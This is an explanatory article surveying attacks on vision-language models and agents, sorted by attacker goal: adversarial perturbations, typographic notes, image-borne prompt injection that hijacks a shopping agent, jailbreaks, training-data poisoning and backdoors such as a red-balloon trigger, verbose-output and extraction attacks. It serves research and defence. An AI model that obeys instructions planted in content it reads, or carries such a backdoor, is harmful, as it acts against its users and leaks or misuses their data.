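# Attacks on multimodal AI systems classified by the attacker's goal, from wrong labels to wrong agent actions

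## How multimodal systems work and what it means to attack one

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, audio or video. The most common kind is the vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. Assistants use these models to describe photographs or read the total on a receipt, and other programs use them to operate a computer from screenshots. An attack on such a system is a deliberate attempt to make it fail. The failure an attacker wants can range from a wrong label on a picture to a wrong movement by a robot. Attackers can reach the system through the picture, the question, the documents it looks up or its training data.

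### From a picture to an answer

Suppose someone gives a model a photograph of a desk and asks what is on it. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) divides the typical model into a vision encoder, a projector and a large language model. The encoder cuts the picture into small squares, called patches, and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then go through layers of self-attention, which add information from the other patches to each vector. The tutorial *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that each resulting vector reflects both local detail and the scene as a whole. These vectors are the visual tokens. The projector converts them into the format that the language model uses for words, and the language model receives them and the question as a single sequence. It then produces the answer one piece of text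 at a time, as any language model does.

In Google's Gemma 3, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 patches, or 4,096 vectors, and averaging neighbouring vectors reduces these to 256 visual tokens. The language model receives only these 256 vectors, not the image's original 2.4 million or so numbers (three colour values for each pixel). If a change in the pixels causes an encoding error, no later stage can check the result against the original image. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, explain that in most perturbation attacks the attacker disturbs the encoder's output, and the error travels through the joining of image and text into the answer.

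The parts are often trained separately at first. Alibaba's Qwen team reports in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) that it started with a published encoder, SigLIP-2, and one of its own language models. It first trained only the small network between them, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images and similar material, and left the two large parts unchanged. It then trained all three together on about a trillion tokens. The three-part description slightly simplifies Qwen3-VL, which also feeds features from three levels of the encoder directly into the first three layers of the language model. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) notes that Qwen3-VL's successor, Qwen3.5, learned natively from mixed text, image and video tokens, but it still has a vision encoder whose tokens are fed in alongside the text. Models handle other kinds of data in a similar way. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026)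 compares recent open models, including Kimi K2.5, which accepts text, images and video, and Nemotron3-Nano-Omni, which also accepts sound. Both answer only in text.

### Search, retrieval and agents

Some models output vectors instead of an answer. Their developers train them to place a photograph of a clock and the words "a clock" close together in a shared embedding space, which holds vectors for both pictures and text. Closeness usually means cosine similarity, which is highest when two vectors point in the same direction. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, made this method standard. To label a picture, a program compares the picture's vector with the vector of each candidate label and picks the closest label. To search a collection, it compares the query's vector with the vector of every stored item. *Pixel as the Common Language* (2026) formalises this search as returning the item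 with the highest relevance score for the query. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an open model that places text, images, audio and video in one space, so that a typed query can retrieve a sound clip.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system uses this kind of search to find documents or images that seem relevant to a user's question, then gives them to a text-generating model along with the question. Google's *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026) lists this as an intended use. A bad search result then leads to a bad answer, and anyone who can add an item to the collection has some chance of getting it to the model.

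An agent is a model inside a loop. The model receives an observation, such as a screenshot, and decides on an action. Ordinary software carries out the action, and the loop starts again with a new screenshot. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, similarly defines agents as software that prompts a model repeatedly, acts on its output and feeds the result back into the next prompt. Robots can run on the same loop, with a camera in place of the screenshot and a vision-language-action model, which turns images and an instruction into movements. Unlike the systems described above, an agent acts on its mistakes, and the effects become part of its later input.

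### The attack as a formula

Write X for everything the model receives, F for the model and F(X) for its output. An attacker adds a change d, so that the output becomes F(X + d). Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, give the standard form, in which d must stay within a stated limit ε and L is a loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from a given answer:

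- Untargeted attack: choose d to make L(F(X + d), correct answer) as large as possible, with the size of d at most ε.
- Targeted attack: choose d to make L(F(X + d), attacker's answer) as small as possible, with the size of d at most ε.

An untargeted attack on an image of a clock succeeds if the model labels it as anything other than a clock, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the specific wrong label the attacker chose, such as "taxi".

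For a picture, the limit commonly caps how much each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) studies attacks on Qwen3-VL with a cap of at most 4 steps, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 116 to 124, a difference hardly anyone would notice. But a picture has millions of these values, and the attacker can change each one in whichever direction helps, so the small changes add up to a large shift in the encoder's output. A change of this kind to a picture is called an adversarial perturbation. For a sticker or patch, the limit is instead on the number of altered pixels, and each can change by any amount.

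*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) found that targeted attacks generally succeeded more often when the limit on the attacker was looser. The model also mattered, with success rates of at least 26% against FastVLM and near 2% against Phi-3.5-Vision at every limit tested.

An attacker can also put a sticky note with the word "taxi" next to the clock. No ε limits this change, so the pixels under the ink can go from white to black, and anyone in the room can read the note. Goh and colleagues first described this typographic attack on CLIP, and *Not What You Asked For* (2026) quotes their phrase for it, "reading first, looking later". The attack needs no calculation and no knowledge of the model. It is also hard to prevent by design because developers want their models to read. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-VL on tens of millions of images of text for that purpose.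 A small limit on d keeps an attack hidden from people, so it has little point when nobody is watching the input, as with an agent that browses on its own.

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, measured the effect with 1,162 photographs of an object beside a note with an unrelated handwritten word. They also made a copy of each photograph with the word painted over in the note's colour, so the two versions differed only in the word. Across 99 CLIP-type models, the word lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. One of OpenAI's CLIP models dropped from 99.2% to 33.9%. Chat models did about as badly overall but varied widely. LLaVA-Llama3, a small open model, fell from 98.1% to 39.5%, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 fell from 99.1% to 52.0%. The strongest lost far less. GPT-4o fell from 99.5% to 96.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 99.3% to 91.1%. All four chat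 models are well behind the current generation. The test was also narrow, because models could choose only between the object and the word on the note. Every error was therefore the attacker's word, and a model could not give the sensible answer that the picture shows a clock with a note saying "taxi".

### Goal, access, knowledge and timing

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four aspects of an attack: the attacker's goal, what the attacker can access or change, what the attacker knows, and when the attack takes place. Descriptions of attacks often conflate these, even though each can vary separately.

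An attacker's goal is the failure they want to cause, and their access is what they can change. This may be only their own messages to the model, a web page the model will later open, some of the training data, or the model's parameters. Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and can compute how each pixel influences the output. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, so they must either try many variants or build the attack on a different model and hope it carries over, which it sometimes does. Gray-box covers everything in between, and Jain and colleagues think it is especially relevant to multimodal systems because a company may put a public vision encoder in front of a secret language model. Finally, an attack can happen during training or use. Poisoning means tampering with training data, or with stored documents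 that a system will retrieve, and it can leave a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears in the input.

A seller might want shopping agents to order her lamp whatever their users asked for. Her goal is a wrong action. She can alter only the photograph in her own listing, knows nothing about the model behind any agent, and attacks while the agents are in use. If an agent's developer published its model, she could become a white-box attacker with the same goal. If she slipped doctored lamp pictures into the data for next year's model, only her access and timing would change. A jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to produce what its developer's rules forbid, can likewise be black-box or white-box, because those terms describe what the attacker knows about the model rather than her goal.

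White-box results are best treated as a worst case because few outsiders have access to a commercial model's internals. Only 16 of 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulated assumed white-box access, while 36 assumed black-box access, 4 assumed gray-box access, and 9 mixed several levels. Coverage is much more uneven across data types. Of the same 65 works, 58 involve images or video and only 9 involve audio, so claims about attacks through sound rest on far less work.

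Attacks also differ in who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, it is usually the user, who gets the model to act against the developer's wishes. In a prompt injection, it is typically a third party who never interacts with the model directly but plants instructions in a web page, an email or an image. The victim is the user who opens it in good faith. Vassilev and colleagues attribute this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through one channel, so text in a fetched document arrives in the same stream as the user's request. A user attempting a jailbreak can also retry many times, whereas a third party's image may get only one chance with each visitor.

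### Counting successes

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet a stated test of success, so rates based on different tests measure different things. *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses several tests. A targeted attack on image search succeeds if the attacker's picture reaches the top one or top five results. In visual grounding, where a model must locate an object in a picture, a targeted attack succeeds if the model's box overlaps the attacker's box by more than half. For an untargeted attack on visual grounding, the "success rate" is instead the drop in accuracy.

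Loose tests can overstate how well an attack works. *VisInject* (2026) criticizes earlier studies that reported success rates of 60 to 80% for images meant to work against any question. Some such tests count an attack as successful whenever the answer differs from the answer to the clean image. Using 6,615 pairs of answers from four open models, *VisInject* separates changing the answer from planting the attacker's chosen content in it, and finds that few images planted that content. Those few cases were concentrated among pictures that looked like screenshots and already contained something resembling a web address or an account name. The looser success rate is therefore nearly irrelevant if the attacker's goal is to send a user to a particular website.

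The other thing a rate needs is a baseline, the number of failures without any attack. Suppose a system gets 20 of 100 pictures wrong on its own and 50 wrong under attack. It has not lost to the attacker 50 times. Assume that the original 20 are still wrong under attack, and that 6 of the 30 new errors happen to be the answer the attacker chose. The same experiment then supports four different rates:

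| What counts as a success | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer under attack | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| Wrong answers beyond the usual 20 | 30 of 100 | 30% |
| Right answers that turned wrong | 30 of 80 | 37.5% |
| Right answers that turned into the attacker's choice | 6 of 80 | 7.5% |

The assumption about the original 20 errors could be false, because a perturbation sometimes corrects an error by accident. From the two totals alone, we can tell only that the attack spoiled between 30 and 50 right answers. Finding the exact number requires the model's answer for each picture before and after the attack. *InfraPatch* (2026), a study of patches on infrared images, compares answers this way. It counts a classification case as valid only if the model got the clean image right. For a yes-or-no question about whether an object is present, it counts an attack as a success only if the answer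 changes from "no" on the clean image to an unambiguous "yes" on the patched one.

The baseline hardly matters in the sticky-note experiment, because most models were almost perfect on the clean photographs. Elsewhere it accounts for much of the result. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a jailbreak study by Chu and colleagues that used 160 supposedly harmful requests. Without any attack, the requests "succeeded" at rates from 31% on one model to 52% on another, partly because many were harmless questions that the models had no reason to refuse, such as how adult websites charge their subscribers.

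The judge that scores each attempt, often another language model, adds its own errors. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which two systems each fail in 50% of attempts and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge misses more real failures in one system and flags more false ones in the other, so the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%, a 14-point gap due entirely to the judge's errors.

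Repeated attempts also inflate the measured success rate. If one attempt works with probability p, at least one of K independent attempts works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 1% and K = 392, the number of responses per request in one study they examine, that probability is 98%. They also sent unaltered requests to the model Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with a good deal of randomness in its replies, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best elaborate jailbreak in Chu and colleagues' comparison had scored 88% on that model, under a slightly different judge. These attacks used only text, but the same arithmetic applies to images. A success rate that allows many tries describes a persistent user far better than an attacker who has placed one image on a web page.

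## How published classifications sort attacks by goal

Most published attacks on multimodal systems aim to cause one of six failures. For each failure, the table gives the output that has to go wrong, the usual test of success and the most likely attacker.

| Attacker's goal | Output under attack | Test of success | Usual attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label or description | A label, caption or answer about an image, sound or video | The answer is wrong, or it is the wrong answer the attacker chose | Anyone who can alter what the system sees or hears |
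| Failed retrieval | A ranked list of search results | The right item drops out of the top results, or the attacker's item enters them | Someone who can add or alter items in the collection |
| Harmful content | Generated text, images or speech | A judge finds content of a named harmful kind | The user, or a third party who supplies an image |
| Jailbreak | The decision to refuse | The model carries out a request that its developer's rules forbid | The user |
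| Prompt injection | The choice of whose instructions to follow | The model obeys an instruction planted in content it is processing | A third party |
| Wrong action | A click, purchase, message or movement | The agent or robot does what the attacker wanted, or fails at its task | A third party who controls something the agent perceives |

Published surveys usually group harmful content and jailbreaks under one heading. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. A doctored picture could make a model insult a user who asked an innocent question, which is harmful output even though the user requested nothing the model should refuse. A model may also break its developer's rules but produce only material that is available in any public library. Failed retrieval needs its own category because a ranking is neither true nor false. Researchers can only check whether the item that belonged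 near the top is still there, or whether the attacker's item has replaced it.

### What each scheme sorts by

People in computer security commonly sort attacks by the property of a system that the attacker violates. Vassilev and colleagues use three such properties for all AI systems. An attack on availability denies other people timely and reliable use of the system. An attack on integrity makes the system work against its purpose and produce what the attacker wants. An attack on privacy extracts restricted information, such as training data, the model's weights or private documents that the model can read. For generative systems they add misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's limits on how the system is used. Misuse does not fit easily under the other three properties, because a jailbroken model can explain how to poison someone while running normally, answering accurately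 and leaking nothing.

Vassilev and colleagues index attacks on predictive systems, which assign labels or numbers, separately from attacks on generative systems, which produce text or images. Evasion, their term for altering an input so that a model misjudges it, appears only in the predictive index. When an attacker makes a vision-language model call a clock a taxi, the model both misreads an image and generates text. The attacker's goal is clearly to violate integrity, but the generative index has no obvious entry for this attack.

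Jain and colleagues classify attacks on multimodal models by the kind of behaviour that fails. They chose this because the same attack can appear in several data types and applications. Sorting by data type would separate attacks that belong together, and sorting by task would not carry over to new tasks. Their four families are integrity attacks, which cause wrong answers to innocent questions; safety attacks, which obtain forbidden content; control attacks, which make the model pursue the attacker's objectives instead of the user's; and training-time attacks, which plant a fault before anyone uses the model.

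Of the 65 studies in the survey, 20 concern integrity, 21 safety, 14 control and 11 training. These add up to 66 because one study, by Tao and colleagues, is in two families. The counts measure what researchers publish, which may differ a good deal from what attackers do. The survey covers only peer-reviewed work on systems with a language model at their core, so it excludes attacks on CLIP-type image search. The count for control is probably low partly because agents are recent and peer review takes time.

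*When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes wrong answers from forbidden ones. It calls an attack camouflage if the output fails to meet the question's logical requirements, and a jailbreak if the output meets them but the model's defences would normally have blocked it. Among camouflage attacks, it distinguishes perceptual deception, such as a false caption, from operational hijacking, in which the error leads to a harmful decision or action. Another category, exploitation, covers attacks that make a model slow or expensive to run.

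Dai and colleagues also argue that earlier surveys left attacks out or contradicted themselves because they sorted by a single criterion. They therefore record both the attacker's goal and how the attacker altered the input, whether by a visual perturbation, a prompt computed from the model's gradients, a deceptive prompt in everyday language, or writing inside an image. This is sensible because two attacks with the same goal may need quite different defences.

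Li and colleagues sort attacks by where the joining of image and text breaks down, rather than by goal. In compromised integration, a fault in one input spreads through the rest of the system. In misalignment, the attacker moves an image's vector away from the text it should match, or towards text it should not. In fused risks, an image and a text that look harmless separately cause harm when combined. The classes also include hallucinations, which are confident false statements that can arise without an attacker. An engineer repairing a model may find this scheme the most useful, since it points to the part that needs work. It is little help in identifying an attack's goal, because it puts an image that makes a model ramble in the same class as images that make it answer requests it would normally refuse.

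Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models*, sort attacks first by whether the input is image, video, audio or speech. Within images they distinguish adversarial attacks, jailbreaks and "data integrity attacks", by which they mean poisoning and backdoors. Vassilev and colleagues use "integrity" differently, counting a clock labelled as a taxi as an integrity violation even if nobody has touched the training data. Jiang and colleagues note that the field has no consensus on what adversarial robustness or safety means.

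Lists for practitioners are organized differently again, because they are meant to tell developers which risks to worry about first. In August, the nonprofit OWASP (2026), known for ranking common software security risks, released a new top ten for applications built on language models. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that OWASP gave a quarter of the weight to a record of real incidents, 6,639 of which it could classify, and three quarters to a community vote. The risk titles, listed in full in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, mix attackers' goals, attackers' methods and developers' mistakes. Sensitive information disclosure is a result attackers want, data and model poisoning is a method, and excessive agency is a design fault, in which a system has more power to act than its job requires.

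Prompt injection comes first on that list. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reports that the entry extends to cross-modal injection, in which instructions are hidden in images, audio or video, and describes this route as increasingly viable and mostly undefended. On that reading, an instruction spoken in a video's soundtrack counts as prompt injection just as a sentence on a web page does. The entry kept first place despite a gap in the incident data, which Invicti attributes mainly to what OWASP calls a "defense effect", meaning that a low count of incidents can reflect defences at work.

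### The same purchase under seven schemes

Take again the lamp seller who can alter only her own product photograph. Her lamp is cheap and painted, and a user has asked a shopping agent for a brass one. She could put a line of text in the photograph telling shopping agents to choose this lamp. Or she could leave the picture looking the same and add a perturbation that makes the model see brass. Applying each scheme's definitions to the two photographs gives the following:

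| Scheme | Photograph with a written instruction | Perturbed photograph |
|---|---|---|
| The six goals | Wrong action, by way of prompt injection | Wrong action, by way of a wrong description |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Integrity, by indirect prompt injection | Integrity, by evasion |
| Jain and colleagues | Control | Control, or integrity if one stops at the misreading |
| Dai and colleagues | Camouflage (operational hijacking), by writing in an image | Camouflage (operational hijacking), by visual perturbation |
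| Li and colleagues | Compromised integration or fused risk | Compromised integration or misalignment |
| Jiang and colleagues | Image: jailbreak | Image: adversarial attack |
| OWASP | Prompt injection, and excessive agency if the agent can pay without asking | Excessive agency, if the agent can pay without asking |

The user receives the same lamp in both cases, so Vassilev and colleagues and Dai and colleagues give both photographs the same goal and differ only over the method. For Li and colleagues, the class of the perturbed photograph depends on whether the seller's calculation merely disturbed the encoder's output or steered it towards the words "brass lamp", which the user would never learn. Even specialists may find that hard to determine. Li and colleagues discuss one attack, by Shayegani and colleagues, under both compromised integration and misalignment.

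The oddest entry is "jailbreak" for the written instruction. The label applies because Jiang and colleagues treat prompt injection as part of jailbreaking. But although the photograph made the agent act against its user, the agent broke no safety rule, because developers don't forbid their models to buy lamps.

Three surveys also classify the same published attack differently. Fu and colleagues used perturbed images to make a language model call tools, such as one for managing a calendar, when the user's text had not asked for this. Jain and colleagues classify it as a control attack, Dai and colleagues as camouflage, and Li and colleagues as compromised integration. The surveys describe the experiment in much the same way and disagree only about its heading.

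The schemes agree most on the distinction between wrong answers and forbidden ones. Integrity versus misuse, integrity versus safety, and camouflage versus jailbreak are three names for nearly the same division. The division is less clear in practice. Jain and colleagues place an attack by Shayegani and colleagues under integrity, although its images steer models towards harmful replies, while Li and colleagues list work by Shayegani and colleagues as a jailbreak.

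Published classifications cover failed retrieval less clearly than other attacker goals. Vassilev and colleagues treat poisoning a document collection as one technique of indirect prompt injection, and Jain and colleagues mention retrieval in a subgroup of control attacks. Neither category fits an attacker who only wants to remove a rival's photograph from search results, because that attack does not require planting an instruction or hijacking an agent. OWASP's "vector and embedding weaknesses" comes closest to a separate heading, but it names the faulty component, not the attacker's goal.

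### Poisoning as a goal or a means

Attackers rarely corrupt a model's training for its own sake, but Jain and colleagues treat doing so as a goal by giving training-time attacks their own family. In Shadowcast, for example, a method by Xu and colleagues, the attacker adds a small number of image-text pairs to the training data that look normal to a person. Li and colleagues explain that training on these pairs brings the model's vectors for one concept close to those for another. When the model later sees a picture of the first concept, it writes about the second.

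Jain and colleagues describe two uses of the poisoning method. One causes errors that resemble misclassification, and the other produces subtler persuasion that uses the model's ability to write. For example, if the pictures show a make of car, a model poisoned to mislabel might call the car by a rival's name. If the goal is persuasion, the model might name the car correctly but praise it without mentioning its recalls.

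A single technique has then served two goals, and each goal needs its own test. A list of correct answers is enough to check whether a model names a car correctly. Slant is much harder to score because a description can be one-sided even when every sentence in it is accurate. The category "wrong label or description" barely covers such a case. The definition of integrity that Vassilev and colleagues use covers it better, since an output that serves the attacker violates integrity even if it is accurate.

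There is still a case for a separate family. Jain and colleagues stress that a planted fault can lie dormant, escape notice during testing and affect everyone who later uses the model. Shadowcast also worked on models with other architectures and after image compression. The defences differ too. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that a dataset's publisher release cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from the files, so that anyone who downloads the data can check that nobody has swapped it. Hashes don't protect an agent from a doctored photograph on a web page.

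But all of these are facts about the attacker's access and timing, and a classification by goal can record them separately. The index by Vassilev and colleagues does this for generative systems, listing data poisoning under both availability and integrity, and backdoor poisoning under both integrity and privacy. Dai and colleagues similarly class BadVLMDriver as operational hijacking, although it works through a backdoor that an attacker plants by poisoning the data. The trigger is an object such as a red balloon, and a driving model with the backdoor may output a command to accelerate when a pedestrian holding one appears.

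Treating poisoning as a means rather than a goal would change Jain and colleagues' counts. Besides Shadowcast, their 11 training-time studies include attacks that insert chosen text into image captions, substitute particular words in a model's answers or cause hallucinations through a poisoned vision encoder. These would all move to the integrity family, which could then replace safety as the largest.

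### Prompt injection as a failure and a route

An attacker who gets a model to obey a planted instruction usually has a further goal. An earlier version of OWASP's entry on prompt injection, reposted as *OWASP LLM01*, lists consequences ranging from disclosed secrets and biased answers to commands executed in connected systems. Vassilev and colleagues link injected instructions to at least three kinds of violation. A model becomes less available if it obeys an instruction to do a slow task before answering, loses integrity if it recommends a fraudulent product, and violates its user's privacy if it forwards private emails to a stranger. Most of the attacks behind these examples used text, but an image or a recording can carry the same instructions. Since injection can serve so many goals, it seems better classified as a method than as a goal.

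On the other hand, an agent that obeys a stranger has failed, whatever the outcome. Suppose the shopping agent reads the instruction in the seller's photograph and puts her lamp in the basket, but the bank declines the payment. A test that counts purchases would score this as a failed attack, even though the agent was as easy to fool as it would have been with a working card. The same test can also count an attack as successful when the agent took no notice of the instruction and bought the painted lamp because it was the cheapest on the page.

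Researchers therefore need to measure whether a model obeys an injected instruction separately from what happens as a result. Injection can keep its row in the table as long as the test measures only obedience. Jain and colleagues' reason for measuring obedience is that control attacks target the mechanism a model uses to decide which instructions take priority, and this mechanism is the same whether the instruction concerns lamps or emails. A developer who strengthens it protects against harms that no one has yet thought to test for. The rate of wrong purchases is more useful to a user who wants to know how much money is at risk.

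### Attacks with two goals

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that objectives are "not mutually exclusive" and assign each attack to its primary one, but they count one study twice. In that study, Tao and colleagues replaced the captions of certain training images with jailbreak prompts. The trained model then produced harmful content when it received one of those images together with a harmful request. The attacker's goal is a jailbreak, so the attack needs only one entry if poisoning is recorded as the means.

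Many other attacks that seem to fit two categories are chains, in which an early failure makes a later one possible. For example, a perturbed photograph causes a misreading, which causes an agent to make a purchase. Dai and colleagues describe operational hijacking as an advanced form of perceptual deception because hijacking often depends on deceiving the model's perception first. It makes sense to classify a chain by the last failure the attacker needs and to note the earlier ones as steps.

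This rule does not settle every case. Gu and colleagues found that a single adversarial image could jailbreak a large population of agents. Jiang and colleagues, who describe how compromised agents pass the harmful behaviour on to others, call this an "infectious jailbreak". Jain and colleagues classify it as a control attack because the danger lies in the spread from agent to agent. Either choice is defensible, depending on whether the attacker's main goal is taken to be the forbidden output or command over the agents.

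Some attacks have two goals. Vassilev and colleagues mention a blend of integrity and privacy violations, in which an attacker instructs a model to obtain information about its user and then leak it. The lamp seller might likewise want both a sale and the buyer's home address. Suppose that in 100 attempts the agent buys the lamp 40 times, reveals the address 25 times and does both 15 times. The attacker then achieves at least one goal in 50% of attempts (40 + 25 − 15) and both in 15%. A paper that reports only the 50% figure leaves out how seldom the attacker achieves both goals.

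Classifying an attack by goal also requires knowing the goal. Researchers know it in an experiment because they chose it. After a real incident, an investigator may know only that an agent misread a photograph and bought the wrong lamp, which could be due to a dishonest seller or an ordinary mistake. This is one reason to be careful when comparing surveys of experiments with rankings such as OWASP's, which draw partly on incident records.

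### Delay, cost and theft

The six goals leave out attacks that make a system slow, expensive or unavailable. Verbose Images, by Gao and colleagues, is the best-known multimodal example. It uses imperceptible image perturbations to make vision-language models give needlessly long answers. A language model stops writing when it produces a special end marker. The perturbation delays that marker and makes the model's choice of words less certain and more varied.

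The end marker is a good target because making it less likely lengthens the answer. As a simplification, suppose the chance of stopping is q at every step. The average answer is then 1/q pieces of text long, so lowering q from 1% to 0.25% lengthens it from 100 pieces to 400. The model does a round of computation for each piece, so the longer answer takes more time and energy. It may still be correct, so a test for wrong answers could miss the attack. A more natural measure than a success rate is how much the attack increases the answer's length, time or energy use compared with the unaltered image.

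Dai and colleagues classify Verbose Images under exploitation. The attack makes users wait longer and use up their quotas, and many such attacks at once could bring down a provider's servers. Dai and colleagues also suspect that step-by-step reasoning gives attackers a new opportunity, because a model that already writes long chains of reasoning could be led to write even longer ones. Jiang and colleagues describe the attack as a threat to availability, and it would also come under availability in Vassilev and colleagues' classification. Jain and colleagues' classification has no family for it. Practitioners seem to be taking the problem more seriously. Respan reports that "unbounded consumption" rose from tenth to sixth place in OWASP's ranking.

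Availability attacks include more than those that force long answers. Vassilev and colleagues describe injected instructions that tell a chatbot it may not use its search function. The chatbot keeps running and may give no false answers, but its user loses part of the service. In the six-goal table, this attack counts as prompt injection if success means that the chatbot obeys the injected instructions. The table has no row for the loss of the function.

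The other large omission is theft of information about the model or its training data. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish several aims. In training data extraction, the attacker gets a model to reproduce material from its training set. In membership inference, the attacker tries to learn whether a particular record, such as one patient's scan, was in the training set. In model extraction, the attacker works out details of the model itself. Carlini and colleagues did this to commercial language models using only queries, recovering the width of the models' internal vectors and one layer of their parameters, up to symmetries.

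Other attackers try to extract the developer's hidden instructions to the model, which may be trade secrets. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of such prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. These results come from text, so they are little help in judging how easily an image could extract such prompts.

Leaks of a user's own data are partly covered already, since an agent that emails a private file to a stranger has taken a wrong action. Dai and colleagues classify the extraction of private data as a jailbreak, which works well for some cases. Their multimodal example is an attack that got GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, to identify people in photographs and draw sensitive conclusions about them. The model would ordinarily have refused, so the jailbreak label is fair. Membership inference fits much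 less well, because the attacker may send only permitted questions, receive only correct answers, and still learn from the model's confidence whether an example was in its training data.

These thefts need different defences, which confirms that they are separate goals. Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much anyone can learn about a single training record, protects against membership inference. Vassilev and colleagues point out that it gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the data and not the model. The thefts are also tested differently. In membership inference, the attacker guesses whether a picture was in the training set, so if half of the test pictures were, random guessing is right 50% of the time and only accuracy above that counts as a leak.

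## Wrong labels and false descriptions

An attacker's simplest goal is to make a model mislabel a picture. One wrong label is enough for the attack to succeed, and anyone who knows the right label can check it. Attackers can also cause errors in models that describe pictures in sentences, but researchers then have to decide how wrong a description must be for the attack to count as successful.

### Choosing a label by similarity

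Suppose a program uses CLIP to label a photograph of a clock, and its list of candidate captions contains "a photo of a clock" and "a photo of a wristwatch". The program first finds the cosine similarity between the photograph and each caption. Iablochnikov and Rogachev (2024), in *Attacks on Multimodal Models*, give the formula behind the next step, which turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1:

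p(caption i) = exp(t × sᵢ) / [exp(t × s₁) + exp(t × s₂) + … + exp(t × sₙ)]

Here sᵢ is the photograph's similarity to caption i, and t is a scale factor that the model learns in training. In CLIP, t is about 100.

If the similarities are 0.28 for the clock and 0.25 for the wristwatch, the exponents are 28 and 25. Since exp(3) is about 20, the clock gets 20 times the wristwatch's share, or about 95% against 5%. A difference of only 0.03 in similarity therefore produces a result that looks confident. An attacker who lowers the clock's similarity by 0.03 and raises the wristwatch's by the same amount gets 95% for the wristwatch. About half that shift is enough to change the label, because the program picks the largest share.

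Each share also measures only how well a caption matches the photograph relative to the other captions on the list. A photograph of a sandwich would be labelled a clock or a wristwatch too, possibly with a share of 95%. A high share is therefore weak evidence that a label is true, and a user can't rely on a drop in confidence to reveal an attack.

### Any wrong label or a chosen one

The usual loss for this task is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of a label's share. It is close to 0 when the label has nearly the whole share and grows as the share shrinks. With this loss, the two objectives that Jain and colleagues give become, for a change d within the limit ε:

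- Untargeted: choose d to make −ln p(clock) as large as possible.
- Targeted: choose d to make −ln p(taxi) as small as possible.

If "a photo of a taxi" is added to the list with a similarity of 0.15, the loss before any attack is about 0.05 for the clock and about 13 for the taxi. The untargeted attacker needs any other caption to score higher than the clock, and the wristwatch is only 0.03 behind. The targeted attacker has to get the taxi, which starts 0.13 behind the clock, above both the clock and the wristwatch. A longer list of captions usually increases the difference in difficulty, because more captions are likely to score close to the clock and the taxi has to beat all of them. If there are only two labels, such as "tumour" and "no tumour", the two tasks are the same.

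In practice, untargeted attacks succeed far more often than targeted ones. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* tested both on four open models, using a language model to judge whether two descriptions had the same content. When each colour value could change by up to 5% of its range, or about 13 of 255 steps, untargeted attacks succeeded in 93% to 99.8% of attempts and targeted ones in 2% to 41%. Phi-3.5-Vision hardly ever gave the attacker's description, but it failed to give the right one in 93% of untargeted attempts. The targeted task was harder than many attackers would need, because the researchers paired the pictures at random, so an attack might have to make a model describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp.

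Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SGHA-Attack*, applied both tests to the same altered pictures, 100 for each commercial model. With changes of up to 16 steps, GPT-4o failed to give the correct description in 97% of cases and gave the attacker's in 79%. For Claude 3.5, the rates were 67% and 26%. When the researchers halved the limit to 8 steps and ran the calculation for a third as long, GPT-4o's rates fell to 61% and 20%. Weakening the attack therefore reduced the second rate much more than the first. Both models are now old, and an attack designed only to prevent correct descriptions might have done better on the first test.

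### Scoring a false description

A captioning model writes its own description instead of choosing from a list of labels, so several descriptions of the same photograph could be correct, such as "a clock", "a round timepiece showing ten past four" and "an office wall". Researchers therefore need a rule for when a description is wrong, and another for when it is close enough to the one the attacker wanted. Most use a language model as a judge, a similarity threshold or a list of keywords.

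Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, used an open language model, gpt-oss-20b, to compare each caption with the target text and score it from 0 to 1. They counted any score above 0.5 as a success. Their instructions to the model reserve scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for texts with the same subject but a different perspective or missing details, and 0.8 to 0.9 for closely related descriptions of the same subject. If the target is two giraffes beside a beige building, a caption about a giraffe on open grassland might count as a success with a threshold of 0.5 but not with one of 0.8.

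They also scored the same attack by other rules. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with changes of up to 16 steps, the results were:

| Test of success | Reported success |
|---|---|
| Target's keywords appear in the caption, loosest rule | 83% |
| Judge gpt-oss-20b, score above 0.3 | 72% |
| Target's keywords appear in the caption, middle rule | 61% |
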